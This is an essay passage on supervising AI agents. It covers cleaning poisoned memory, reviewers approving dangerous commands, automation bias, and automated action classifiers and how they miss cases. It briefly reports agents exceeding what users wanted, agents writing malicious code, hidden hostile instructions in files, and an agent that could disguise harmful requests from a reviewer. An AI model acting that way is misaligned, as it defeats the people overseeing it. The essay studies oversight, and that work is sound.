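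Logging where each memory came from allows more precise deletion. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) proposes linking every entry to the user's request and the tool that supplied the content, so that a system could quarantine everything from a compromised session. Some evidence supports deleting by source. *memorywire* (2026) compared seven ways of cleaning a poisoned memory, and deleting entries from untrusted sources did best, with a recovery score of 0.64. Scanning entries for suspicious content scored 0.036, barely better than doing nothing, because a plausible false statement doesn't look like an attack.

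None of the automatic methods could remove a false instruction from an otherwise useful, trusted entry without losing the useful part. The software sends such entries to a person. *When Evidence Changes* (2026) cites a test in which none of five memory systems reliably stopped using withdrawn records, so a rule requiring deletion should also require a check that the agent no longer retrieves the deleted information.

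People can also review memories before the agent keeps them. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes VerificAgent, a system that works this way. Frazier and Joseph point out that asking users after every prompt would be so tedious that they might give up on the agent or agree to everything. A short list at the end of a job would be more manageable, provided each note is in plain language and shows what it is based on.

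Finally, the user can restore the memory from a checkpoint saved before the error. This removes the error and any later copies of it, but also everything the agent has learned since the checkpoint. Somebody also has to know when the error entered the memory, which is difficult to work out if an attack does nothing for a month.

### One agent under three policies

Suppose the theatre's agent starts its January job with three notes in its persistent memory. The first is the false belief that subscribers hold one account per household. The second is the manager's valid prohibition on emailing subscribers who want letters only, whose names are in a separate spreadsheet. The third is the useful fact that the old database writes the month before the day. The manager now asks the agent to import 600 records that the first job missed and to email everyone about renewing their subscriptions.

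The table compares a full wipe, a selective wipe that deletes whatever the agent worked out for itself, and a review in which the manager reads the notes before the job begins.

| | Full wipe | Selective wipe | Reviewed memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief about households | Deleted, but the agent may form it again | Deleted, but the agent may form it again | Deleted if the manager spots it |
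| Ban on emailing letters-only subscribers | Lost | Kept | Kept |
| Date format | Lost, but easy to rediscover | Lost, but easy to rediscover | Kept |
| Mother's and daughter's merged records | Still merged | Still merged | Still merged |

Losing the date format does little harm. An agent that assumes the day comes first would misread 3/4 as April 3 instead of March 4, but it would soon reach a date such as 3/25, which makes sense only if the month comes first. But nothing in the database would reveal the ban on emails. The agent has no reason to open the spreadsheet, so after a full wipe it would probably email people who had asked it not to.

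The selective wipe gives a better result, but it depends on accurate labels. If the agent had written a single note saying "one account per household, so email the account holder unless they want letters only", deleting it would also remove the ban. A reviewer could separate the false belief from the ban, and reading three notes takes a minute. But the false belief sounds plausible, and the manager is more likely to question it if the agent also recorded that it inferred this from two people with the same surname and address.

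None of the three policies repairs the database, which could undo the benefit of a wipe. The first job merged people who shared a surname and address, so many families now appear as one subscriber. An agent with no memory could conclude again from those records that each household has one account. The theatre would need to use the old database to separate the merged subscribers before it wiped the agent's memory.

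## Do reviewers catch what an agent gets wrong?

A sign-off protects the theatre's subscribers only if the manager notices a problem and refuses to approve the work. The manager needs to see the relevant facts, such as the birth dates of the people whose records the agent has merged, and understand that different birth dates mean different people. They also need time to look and the freedom to say no. If the director has promised that the new system will open on Tuesday evening, a manager who doubts the merging rule on Monday night may approve it anyway.

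A review can fail if any of these four conditions is missing. If each one held independently in 80% of reviews, all four would hold in only 41%.

### How closely people supervise agents

Anthropic's February 2026 study shows how its customers supervised agents in late 2025 and early 2026. It used a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single requests to use a tool) from agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. It also used data from Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow whole sessions, and based some of its results on 500,000 of them.

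The median run in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, so the user was probably still at the keyboard when the agent stopped. But the longest runs were getting longer. In October 2025, one run in a thousand lasted more than about 25 minutes, and by January the same fraction lasted more than 45. The increase was steady across new model releases, which suggests that users were also becoming more trusting or more ambitious.

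New users let Claude Code act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of runs compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic uses these figures to argue that experienced users still supervise their agents.

That is plausible, but the interruptions are weak evidence that users were catching mistakes. In about a third of them, the user supplied missing technical information or a correction. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users wanted to do the next step themselves. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more guidance, and people who found the agent unreliable may have stopped using it before their 750th session.

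People were less involved where the work was harder. Among the agents that customers had built, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on the most complex. Claude Code partly compensated by stopping to ask questions, which it did more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This helps when an agent detects its own uncertainty, but the theatre's agent treated its merging rule as correct, so it would not have asked about it.

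Only 0.8% of tool calls appeared to be irreversible, such as an email to a customer, but that is still about 8,000 actions in the sample. Of all tool calls, about 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, and 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way. Claude made these judgments, and Anthropic found that it tended to see human involvement where there was none, so the 73% is probably too high. The researchers also couldn't connect the tool calls into sessions or always tell real work from tests. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering.

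By August 2026, many users had already stopped signing off on each action, according to newer figures in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. Nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule to allow some commands, and most of those rules were broad enough to let through almost anything.

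### Why a high approval rate proves little

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%. These rates don't show whether users read the prompts, because careful reviewers would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe.

Approval rates don't measure how many dangerous requests reviewers catch. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests, 50 of them dangerous. A perfect reviewer would approve 99.5%, and one who clicks "yes" without looking would approve 100%. A reviewer who approves 97% has refused 300 requests, which might include all 50 dangerous ones or none.

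Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval and only 3% of its requests for individual actions. People evidently push back when asked about something they can judge. But plans also draw more disagreement, since users can reject a safe plan because they prefer a different one. Testing whether reviewers catch dangerous actions requires showing them actions known to be dangerous.

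### Tests with known bad actions

Anthropic studied this with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in an artificial environment. They knew they were taking part in a study but not what it measured. At some point in each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it.

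The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop is consistent with approval fatigue. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permission requests, cites similar evidence from older computer security research that people pay less attention to browser warnings after seeing them repeatedly. But fatigue can't be the whole explanation, since the testers missed more than four in five dangerous commands even near the start.

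They may have cared less than they would at work because none of their own code or data was at risk. Anthropic was also about to replace manual approval as the default, a decision the result supports. Even so, 13.6% is so far from reliable protection that these objections are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

People did much better in a smaller experiment with everyday tasks. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. Eleven of its 18 actions were necessary for the job. The other seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's private messages, were not. People who had to decide on every action blocked 60% of these unnecessary actions.

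Many of their approvals were probably deliberate. Of the 34 people in that group, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, a call nobody had asked for but few would mind. Only seven let it announce publicly that they were travelling. They approved 32% of the unrequested actions other than the phone call.

Yan also tested two ways of asking less often. In one group, a model allowed eight actions and referred the other ten to the user, including all seven that went too far. Users approved 46% of those seven, slightly more than people who saw all 18 prompts did. So fewer prompts didn't make people more selective here, although 18 prompts in about 11 minutes may be too few to tire anyone.

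In another group, people set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions when asked. This group had the weakest protection, but Yan found no reliable difference in how much control the groups felt they had.

The often-repeated claim that people miss a third of dangerous commands comes from a browser game. In scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, the game's creator analysed 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 rounds in which players approved or denied a coding agent's commands. Time pressure made threats harder to catch, but two other conditions should have made them easier to catch: players knew to look for them, and about a third of the commands were threats, far more than in ordinary work. Players also denied many harmless commands.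 The game isn't a controlled study, and its headline figure is weak evidence of the error rate in an office.

Reading an agent's finished work doesn't necessarily reveal what it got wrong. Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *How well can developers detect sabotage from an AI coding agent?* summarises a study in which 94% of developers missed malicious code that their agent had written. When an automated monitor correctly warned them, 56% still merged the code into the project.

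| Source | Who reviewed | What they had to catch | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2026 | 1,053 paid testers | One dangerous command among routine prompts | 13.6% |
| Yan | 34 laypeople, asked about every action | Seven actions beyond the task | 60% |
| scalex.dev | Players of a timed game | Threats among a coding agent's commands | About two-thirds |
| Research-Driven Engineering Leadership | Developers using a coding agent | Malicious code by the agent | 6% |

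These results are too different to average. People did best when the bad action was easy to understand or when they were expecting one, and worst when it was technical and rare, as it usually is for someone supervising a coding agent. The theatre's manager would probably recognise an unwanted email more easily than a faulty merging script.

### Deferring to the machine

Reviewers are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when there are good reasons not to. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012), a systematic review that concentrated on medicine, combined several studies of decision-support software and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of the field, found the bias in experts as well as beginners and concluded that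 neither training nor instructions prevent it.

An October 2026 trial, reported in Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), shows how strong an agent's influence can be. Fifty professional analysts used Claude Code to evaluate an advice programme for a fictional farming cooperative. They had to make several choices between two defensible options, such as whether to measure crops per hectare or per dollar spent. For each choice, the researchers randomly picked an option for the agent to favour, without telling the analysts. They told the agent to stay honest and to change its view if the data clearly pointed the other way.

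In KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. If they had decided independently, they would have agreed with a random pick about half the time. Following the agent on 72% of the choices and deciding the rest independently would produce an 86% match. Yet only 15% mentioned the agent when they explained their reasoning. Turner's *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026) reports that about half of those surveyed considered the final recommendation more their own than the AI's.

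Both options were reasonable, so the analysts made no errors by agreeing, and they might have resisted advice that was plainly wrong. The trial was also small, and the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. But the trial raises a problem for any rule that counts a signature as independent judgment, because a reviewer can sincerely believe they made a decision that the agent largely made for them.

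In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 such policies. Green argued that people mostly can't do the oversight the policies assign them, and that putting a person nominally in charge makes faulty systems look acceptable and lets agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility for the harm. Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both for public review.

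Green wrote about systems that help officials decide things like who gets benefits, but the argument also applies to agents. A law that required the theatre's manager to approve every bulk email could make the manager the person to blame without making subscribers any safer. Applying Green's standard to agents would mean finding out how often managers actually catch a bad email.

In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Crootof, Kaminski and Price agree that adding a person often fails, but point out that people in such systems have purposes besides correcting errors. A person can slow a process down, take responsibility for a decision, or treat the people affected with respect. They want lawmakers to specify the person's purpose and to regulate the person and the machine as one system. A manager who misses half of all faulty emails would still give a wronged subscriber somebody to complain to. But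 if the purpose is to prevent faulty emails, the manager's catch rate matters and should be measured, even if a signature is compulsory.

### Automated reviewers

If people are poor at reviewing hundreds of small actions, another model could review them instead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier, a model that decides which actions to allow and which to block. The agent can read files, and edit those inside the project, without review. Most other actions get a quick yes-or-no check, and the classifier reasons carefully only about those that fail. It is given the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those can't sway its decision.

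Anthropic first tested the classifier on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. It let through about nine of them (17%). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later, so the sample leaves out any dangerous action that nobody noticed.

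In a separate test on 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4%, or about 40. The two percentages have different bases. If ten in every 10,000 actions were dangerous, the classifier would stop about eight, miss two, and block about 40 harmless ones. Five out of six blocks would then be false alarms, even though the classifier blocks only 0.4% of harmless actions.

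False alarms from Claude Code's automated reviewer do less damage than they would from a human reviewer, because the agent receives the refusal and usually finds another way to proceed. Claude Code hands the decision back to the user only after the reviewer blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) may not intend to let it overwrite the project's history. The theatre could have the same problem if a reviewer took a request to email everyone with an expired card as permission to email other people too.

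OpenAI built a similar system for Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with 10,000 actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the agent's isolated workspace and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the remaining 720 and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Under manual approval, the user would have had to review all 720 requests.

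On artificial test cases, OpenAI's reviewer caught 90% of actions that went beyond the user's wishes and 99% of those caused by hidden hostile instructions. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer offers no guarantee. It never sees what the agent does inside the workspace, and an agent deliberately hiding its aims could make a harmful request look harmless.

Newer results for Anthropic's classifier are better. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment with paid testers, and its block rate didn't fall as sessions got longer. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested it with artificial examples designed to find its weaknesses. After Anthropic made changes, the share the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%.

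Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't clearly asked for occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is less convincing because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

The strongest-looking result comes from a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 attacks using hostile instructions hidden in web pages and files succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But auto mode's checks can account for little of this result, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded on average when the models ran without permission checks. Willison (2026) agrees with Anthropic that auto mode is better than constant prompts but wants independent confirmation. He doubts that any classifier could stop an agent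 from installing a malicious package that a project's own instructions presented as a normal step.

Automatic review also has gaps where its designers assumed there was little risk. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports on a stress test in which 37% of the actions that changed something were file edits inside the project, which the classifier did not check. If the theatre's subscriber list were a file in the agent's project folder, merging the mother's record with her daughter's could also bypass review.

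Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans in August 2026, but still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. This is a sensible division of labour. The evidence favours a classifier over a tired person for routine technical commands, but none of these tests compared a classifier with a well-informed person looking carefully at one important decision.

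### Giving reviewers something they can judge

An approval prompt should show both the command and what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had set the agent to proceed without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, with some cases involving both. A request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. The theatre's manager would learn nothing from "Run merge.py", but would probably stop at "Combine 312 pairs of subscribers, 40 of which have different birth dates".

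Reviewers also need help narrowing down what they read. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) estimates that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. By August, the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. People could not honestly follow a rule that required them to review all of that work.

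In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) look for a way to pick out the decisions that matter. Their method divides the record of a run into separate pieces of behaviour and, for each one, groups the user's request, the agent's actions and the agent's report, with links to the original evidence. A monitoring model then reads these groups and flags choices for the user to check. In the theatre's case, a good report would show that the agent had treated a shared surname and address as proof that two records belonged to the same person, and would link to both records, which have different birth dates.

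The researchers tested eight models on 100 real programming sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent did. Each model saw only what happened before the objection. The models found at least one piece of the right evidence in 34% to 55% of cases when given the original record, and all eight improved with the organised version, to between 37% and 61%.

When three of the models reviewed the original text, their average success rate fell from 67% on the shortest third of records to 42% on the longest third. Organising the evidence raised that last figure by about 11 points, but the models still missed the error in nearly half of the longest records.

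In another part of the benchmark, the researchers changed what a program did in ways that its existing tests didn't detect. One change made a program accept an answer with a similar meaning where the specification required an exact match. This resembles the theatre's problem, since "4,800 records copied, no errors" would be true even if the merging rule were bad. Sun and colleagues tested models, not people, so their results don't establish that a manager who received such a report would make a better decision. The manager might ignore it, like the developers who ignored a correct warning about malicious code.

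Any such report can leave out the important part, so a random sample is still useful. If one merge in 20 is wrong, a sample of 20 has a 64% chance of including at least one bad merge, and a sample of 60 has a 95% chance. Checking 60 pairs of birth dates might take the manager ten minutes. Sampling works well for errors that recur throughout the job, but it would probably miss the one time the agent used an administrator's password.

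Reviewing a plan before the work starts has the advantage that changing course is still easy. *Why AI Agents Still Need You*, a small study that supports working in stages, followed 19 developers as they used an agent on 33 problems in projects they knew. They solved about half, and those who worked step by step were more successful than those who handed over the whole problem at once. The developers chose how to work, so skill or the type of problem could explain some of the difference. Reviewing a plan to "merge duplicates" also would not have revealed the theatre's error unless the plan described how the agent would recognise duplicates.

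People can also do well when a machine directs their attention. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested a Microsoft agent that sorts suspicious emails reported by staff. Security analysts who used it were 77% more accurate than those who didn't, and found up to 6.5 times as many real threats per minute. Both the order in which the agent presented the emails and its explanations made them more efficient. But Microsoft was testing its own product, and the analysts were experts whose whole job was to look for threats, whereas the theatre's manager is also selling tickets.

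Finally, an organisation can test its reviewers with planted errors, a more direct test than the quiz in Schulman's leash. The theatre could occasionally slip a false merge into the manager's sample, with no effect on the real database, and record whether the manager caught it. Anthropic did much the same to its paid testers when it swapped one prompt for a dangerous command. If the manager caught 18 out of 20 planted errors, the theatre would know that the review works for that kind of error, but if they caught three, it would need a different safeguard before any real emails went out.

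## How often, and before which actions, should an agent stop?

How often reviews are worth holding depends partly on how many errors the reviewer catches, what each review costs and how quickly damage builds up. A small model can show how these factors trade off. Its numbers are invented, so a real theatre couldn't use it to decide how often to check its agent, but it shows what anyone setting an interval would need to find out.

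### A model of scheduled reviews

Suppose a person reviews an agent's work every τ hours. Each review costs k, including the reviewer's time and the delay. The agent makes reversible errors at a constant rate of λ per hour, and each error costs c an hour until somebody catches it. Each review catches each remaining error with probability p.

An error that begins at a random moment waits half an interval, on average, for the next review. If p is 1, that review ends it. Otherwise the reviewer needs 1/p reviews on average, which adds another 1/p − 1 intervals. The average error therefore lasts τ(1/p − 1/2) hours, and reviews and errors together cost this much per hour:

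k/τ + λcτ(1/p − 1/2)

More frequent reviews raise the first part and lower the second. The total is lowest when the two parts are equal, which gives the best interval:

τ = √(k / (λc(1/p − 1/2)))

Suppose a review costs $50, an error occurs on average once every 50 hours (λ = 0.02), and each error costs $1,000 an hour until it is caught. A reviewer who catches every error should then check every 2.2 hours, and reviews and errors together would cost about $45 an hour. A reviewer who catches half of the existing errors at each check should check every 1.3 hours.

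Because of the square root, the best interval only doubles if a new model makes a quarter as many errors. The interval also doesn't need to be exact, since doubling or halving it raises the total cost by just 25%. *New Approximate Solutions per Unit of Time for Periodically Checked Systems* (Rodrigues Dias, 2006) shows the same pattern for machines whose faults stay hidden until inspection. In one case, a simple formula missed the best interval by 13.6%, but the cost rose by only 0.6%.

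A fairly rough rule for one kind of work could therefore still be useful. A single interval for all agents would be much worse. An agent that makes a hundredth as many errors needs a review only every 22 hours, and reviewing it every 2.2 hours would make the combined loss from reviews and errors five times as large as necessary.

The model also gives a reason to require reviews. Suppose the theatre bears only $250 of the $1,000 hourly loss and its subscribers bear the rest. The theatre's own best interval is then 4.5 hours, and errors last twice as long as they would if it counted everyone's losses. The total cost is 25% above the minimum. Any legally required interval between 1.1 and 4.5 hours would do at least as well, but a regulator who guessed twelve hours or ten minutes would make things worse.

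### Why the reviewer misses errors

The figure of 1.3 hours assumes that a reviewer who misses an error has the same chance of catching it next time. That is plausible for random samples, since each review looks at different records. But a reviewer may catch half of all errors because they understand only half of them. If the theatre's manager doesn't know what the merging script does, checking it every hour won't help.

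In that case, more frequent reviews reduce the harm from only half the errors, so the best interval between reviews lengthens to 3.2 hours.

Approval fatigue also lengthens the best interval between reviews. The model can include it by making the catch rate p depend on the number of hours between reviews, τ, with 1/p = 1 + (2/τ)². This formula is also invented, and was chosen for simplicity. Under it, the reviewer catches 20% of standing errors when reviewing every hour, 50% every two hours and 80% every four. The hourly cost becomes 130/τ + 10τ, which is lowest at about 3.6 hours.

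| Time between reviews | Hourly cost, perfect reviewer | Reviewer who catches half each time | Reviewer who tires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $60 | $80 | $140 |
| 2 hours | $45 | $85 | $85 |
| 4 hours | $53 | $133 | $73 |
| 8 hours | $86 | $246 | $96 |
| 12 hours | $124 | $364 | $131 |

A regulator might see reviewers checking every two hours and missing half of the errors. If the misses are due to chance, the regulator should order more frequent reviews. If they are due to fatigue, reviewing every 1.3 hours would lower the catch rate to about 30%, and the average error would last 3.7 hours instead of three. The regulator can't tell which is true from the overall catch rate, but an organisation could find out by planting errors and varying how often reviews happen.

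The model also assumes a constant hazard rate. If the risk of an error quadruples during a run, the interval between checks should halve by the end. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* allows the frequency of checks to vary over time in this way. Another study of machine inspection, *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections*, gives an exact method for scheduling tests that can miss a fault and take time to carry out.

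### Saved checkpoints and hidden errors

Computer engineers faced a similar problem in deciding how often a running program should save its progress. Saving too often wastes computing time, but saving too seldom means redoing more work after a crash. *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* (Young, 1974) approximates the best interval as √(2δM), where δ is the time a save takes and M is the average time between failures. At one installation, a save took 15 seconds and failures came about every 14.7 hours, so the best interval was about 21 minutes.

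If the reviewer is perfect, the review formula is Young's formula with M = 1/λ, or 50 hours, and δ = k/c. A $50 review costs as much as three minutes (0.05 hours) of an error at $1,000 an hour, so the interval is √(2 × 0.05 × 50), which is again 2.2 hours.

Young's approximation works when failures are rare compared with saves. Daly (2006), in *A higher order estimate of the optimum checkpoint interval for restart dumps*, derived a more exact version. If a save takes five minutes and the program fails once a day on average, Daly's method gives an interval of 117 minutes and Young's gives 120. If the program fails every 15 minutes, Daly's gives nine minutes and Young's gives 12. Daly also found that the time it takes to restart after a crash doesn't affect the best interval.

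Both formulas assume somebody notices a failure immediately. A mistaken merging rule is more like a silent error, which corrupts data without stopping the program, so the latest copy may already contain the error. If the theatre's harness kept only its last five hourly copies, all of them would include bad merges by nine on Monday evening, ten hours after the agent made the rule.

*On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (Aupy, Benoit and colleagues, 2013) proved that late detection need not change how often a system saves, provided it keeps every copy and can identify the last good one. The delay adds the same loss to each error whatever the schedule. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2024) found instead that when detection is very slow, the interval between saves should be at least as long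 as the delay. A system that keeps only its latest copy would need such a long interval, because otherwise it would overwrite the last good copy before anyone found the error.

Aupy and colleagues recommend verifying the work immediately before saving it. If the verification is reliable, the system always has a good copy to return to. The theatre would therefore save a copy after each successful review and keep it until the next one. Since the manager will sometimes miss an error, the theatre should also keep some older copies.

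*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) derives a version of Young's formula for agents. In this model, a check finds any error made since the last check, and the agent redoes every step since then. If a check takes v times as much work as a step and each step has a small chance e of going wrong, the best gap between checks is roughly √(v/e) steps. Young's formula has an extra 2 inside the square root because a crash stops the program about halfway between checkpoints, on average. An agent with a hidden error continues until the next check, so it has twice as much work to redo.

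They tested this with GPT-6 Astra on chains of 16 arithmetic steps. The model made an error in about 5% of steps, and only 51 of 100 chains were correct without checks. They predicted from earlier data that checking every four steps would be the most efficient way to keep failures below 10%. The prediction held on 100 new chains, of which one failed. This supports the formula well, but an ordinary program could verify the arithmetic almost perfectly, which is rarely possible for office work. Some steps were also much more error-prone than others, so evenly spaced checks may not be best.

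### When to ask before an action

Scheduled reviews generally can't limit damage that happens all at once. Suppose the theatre's agent also makes an instant, irreversible error once in 1,000 hours, at a cost of $50,000. This adds $50 to the average hourly cost, whether the review interval τ is an hour or a week. Unless a review happens to reveal what the agent is about to do, somebody has to stop the action itself to prevent the damage.

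A simple rule determines when asking first is worthwhile. Let q be the chance that an action is wrong, L the loss if it is, and a the cost of asking. Without a question, the expected loss is qL. With one, it is a + (1 − p)qL, since the reviewer still misses some errors. Asking therefore pays when

p × q × L > a.

Suppose a question costs the theatre $20 in time and delay, and the manager catches 60% of bad requests.

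| Action | Chance it is wrong | Loss if wrong | Expected saving from asking | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send one standard receipt | 1% | $5 | $0.03 | No |
| Email 900 subscribers | 5% | $2,000 | $60 | Yes |
| Delete the old database | 0.1% | $200,000 | $120 | Yes |

The deletion is 50 times less likely to be wrong than the emails, but asking about it is worth twice as much. An agent that asks only when it is unsure would ask about the emails instead. The possible loss is also easier to know in advance than the chance of an error, so it is a better basis for a list of mandatory checks. If one request in 1,000 is wrong, a $20 question is worth asking before any action that could lose more than about $33,000.

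The answer also depends on how many bad requests the reviewer catches. If the manager caught only 13.6% of them, as the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment did, asking about the emails would save less than $14 and no longer be worth the $20 it costs. Asking about the deletion would save $27 and still be worth it, but neither approval would offer much protection. The theatre could instead make errors reversible, by holding every mass email for an hour so that someone can cancel it or by keeping a backup the agent can't reach.

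Trivial questions can also make the manager less likely to catch serious mistakes. If dozens of requests to send receipts meant the manager caught 50% of bad mass emails instead of 60%, each mass email would cost the theatre another $10 on average. A rule that requires approval for more actions could therefore weaken protection against the most harmful ones.

### Does splitting a long run help?

Splitting a long task into short runs, as people often suggest, does not by itself improve an agent's chance of success if its hazard rate is constant and any error spoils the whole job. For example, an agent with a half-life of five hours has a 25% chance of completing a ten-hour task. If the task is split into ten one-hour runs, each run has an 87% chance of success, and the chance that all ten succeed is still 25%.

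Now suppose a reviewer checks each hour's work, catches half of the failures, and never rejects good work. The agent redoes any hour the reviewer rejects. Of 1,000 attempts at an hour's work, about 871 are good and 129 are bad. The reviewer accepts all the good ones and about 65 bad ones, so about 93% of accepted hours are good. The chance that all ten accepted hours are good is about 49%. If the reviewer catches 90% of failures, that chance rises to about 86%.

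The improvement requires at least ten reviews and about an extra hour of the agent's work. Wrongful rejections mostly add time. If the better reviewer also rejected one good hour of work in ten, the chance of success would fall only to 85%, but the agent would need 12.6 hours instead of 11.3. The calculation matches a result that Zhao and colleagues proved for imperfect checks.

These figures apply if the harness can undo a rejected hour of work and each retry is a fresh attempt. If the agent chose the same merging rule every time, retrying would not help unless the reviewer explained what was wrong.

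They also depend on a constant hazard. The next table adds an agent with a falling hazard (Weibull shape 0.6) and one with a rising hazard (Weibull shape 1.5). All three agents have a half-life of five hours, and each new run starts the hazard curve from the beginning.

| Hazard | One ten-hour run | Ten runs, no checks | Checks catch half | Checks catch 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | 35% | 7% | 25% | 74% |
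| Constant | 25% | 25% | 49% | 86% |
| Rising | 14% | 54% | 73% | 94% |

If an agent's risk of failure falls as it runs, restarting it at each review does more harm than the review prevents, even if the reviewer catches half of the failures. The evidence on real agents doesn't settle how the risk changes over time, so it would be safer to require reviews but let the agent keep its working record, because a pause doesn't send it back to the risky first hour.

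### An experiment on when users should check

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) studied the timing of checks in *When Should Users Check?*, first by watching eight people use commercial agents for tasks such as planning a trip. Participants usually looked at the final result and, if it was wrong, searched the history from the beginning for the first mistake. They corrected it and waited while the agent redid everything after it. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end.

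The researchers used this pattern to build a model for scheduling checks. They assumed that one wrong step makes all later steps wrong and that the user always finds the error. For each possible next check, the model adds the time needed to confirm the work to the expected time for finding an error and redoing the steps. It works backwards from the last step to find the quickest schedule. In a simulated 16-step task, this schedule had checks after almost every step when each step had a 70% chance of success, but only a check of the end result when each had a 99% chance. When a few steps in the middle were less reliable than the rest, the schedule had more checks there.

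In the main experiment, 48 people supervised a simulated agent that filled a shopping cart, edited an image and played a cooking game. Each person did every task twice, once with checks at the times the model chose and once with a single check at the end. The extra checks reduced the average time from 265 seconds to 229 (13.54%), and 39 people (81%) preferred them.

Intermediate checks gave almost all their benefit when the error came early, saving about 29% of the time. They saved only about 2% when the error came in the middle, and added 4.5% when it came late. Each check also took 38% less time than a check of the entire job, because people had less to read. The interval formula, however, treats review time as fixed. If part of it grows with the amount of work to read, that part takes the same time per hour of work on any schedule, so only the fixed part should affect the interval.

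The 13.54% time saving is probably higher than ordinary use would produce, because every trial contained an error. At the error rates the researchers assumed, about a third of runs would have no errors, and extra checks only slow those runs down. More reliable agents would benefit even less. The experiment also measured time, not harm, so it can't show whether a check would have prevented a harmful mistake.

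People were unreliable judges of when to check. Many thought the shopping task was trivial and wanted few checks, although agents often failed at it. Zhou and colleagues suggest exploring mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's estimated accuracy. This fits the rule for asking, under which an agent should ask if the possible loss is large enough, even when an error is unlikely.

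### When agents should ask for information

An agent may also need to stop because its instructions are incomplete. *LHAW* (2026), a collection of deliberately incomplete tasks for testing agents, describes an ideal agent as one that asks for clarification when the expected value of the answer outweighs the interruption, the delay and any loss of the user's trust. The same rule applies to approvals, but the value of a clarification also changes as the work proceeds.

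Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured that change on 84 of these tasks. They withheld part of the instructions until the agent had completed 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the expected number of actions. For one set of tasks, the table shows how often agents succeeded at least once in three tries when the missing part was the goal or the data source.

| When the agent got the missing information | Goal | Data source |
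|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
| After 10% | 78% | 46% |
| After 30% | 50% | 36% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% |
| After 70% | 39% | 32% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

An agent that learns the goal late has already built the wrong thing, but it can sometimes find the data by looking around. These tasks took only six to 20 actions, so "after 10%" means after the first action or two. The result is therefore better evidence for confirming the goal before work begins, as in a plan review, than for stopping at any particular point in a 32-hour job.

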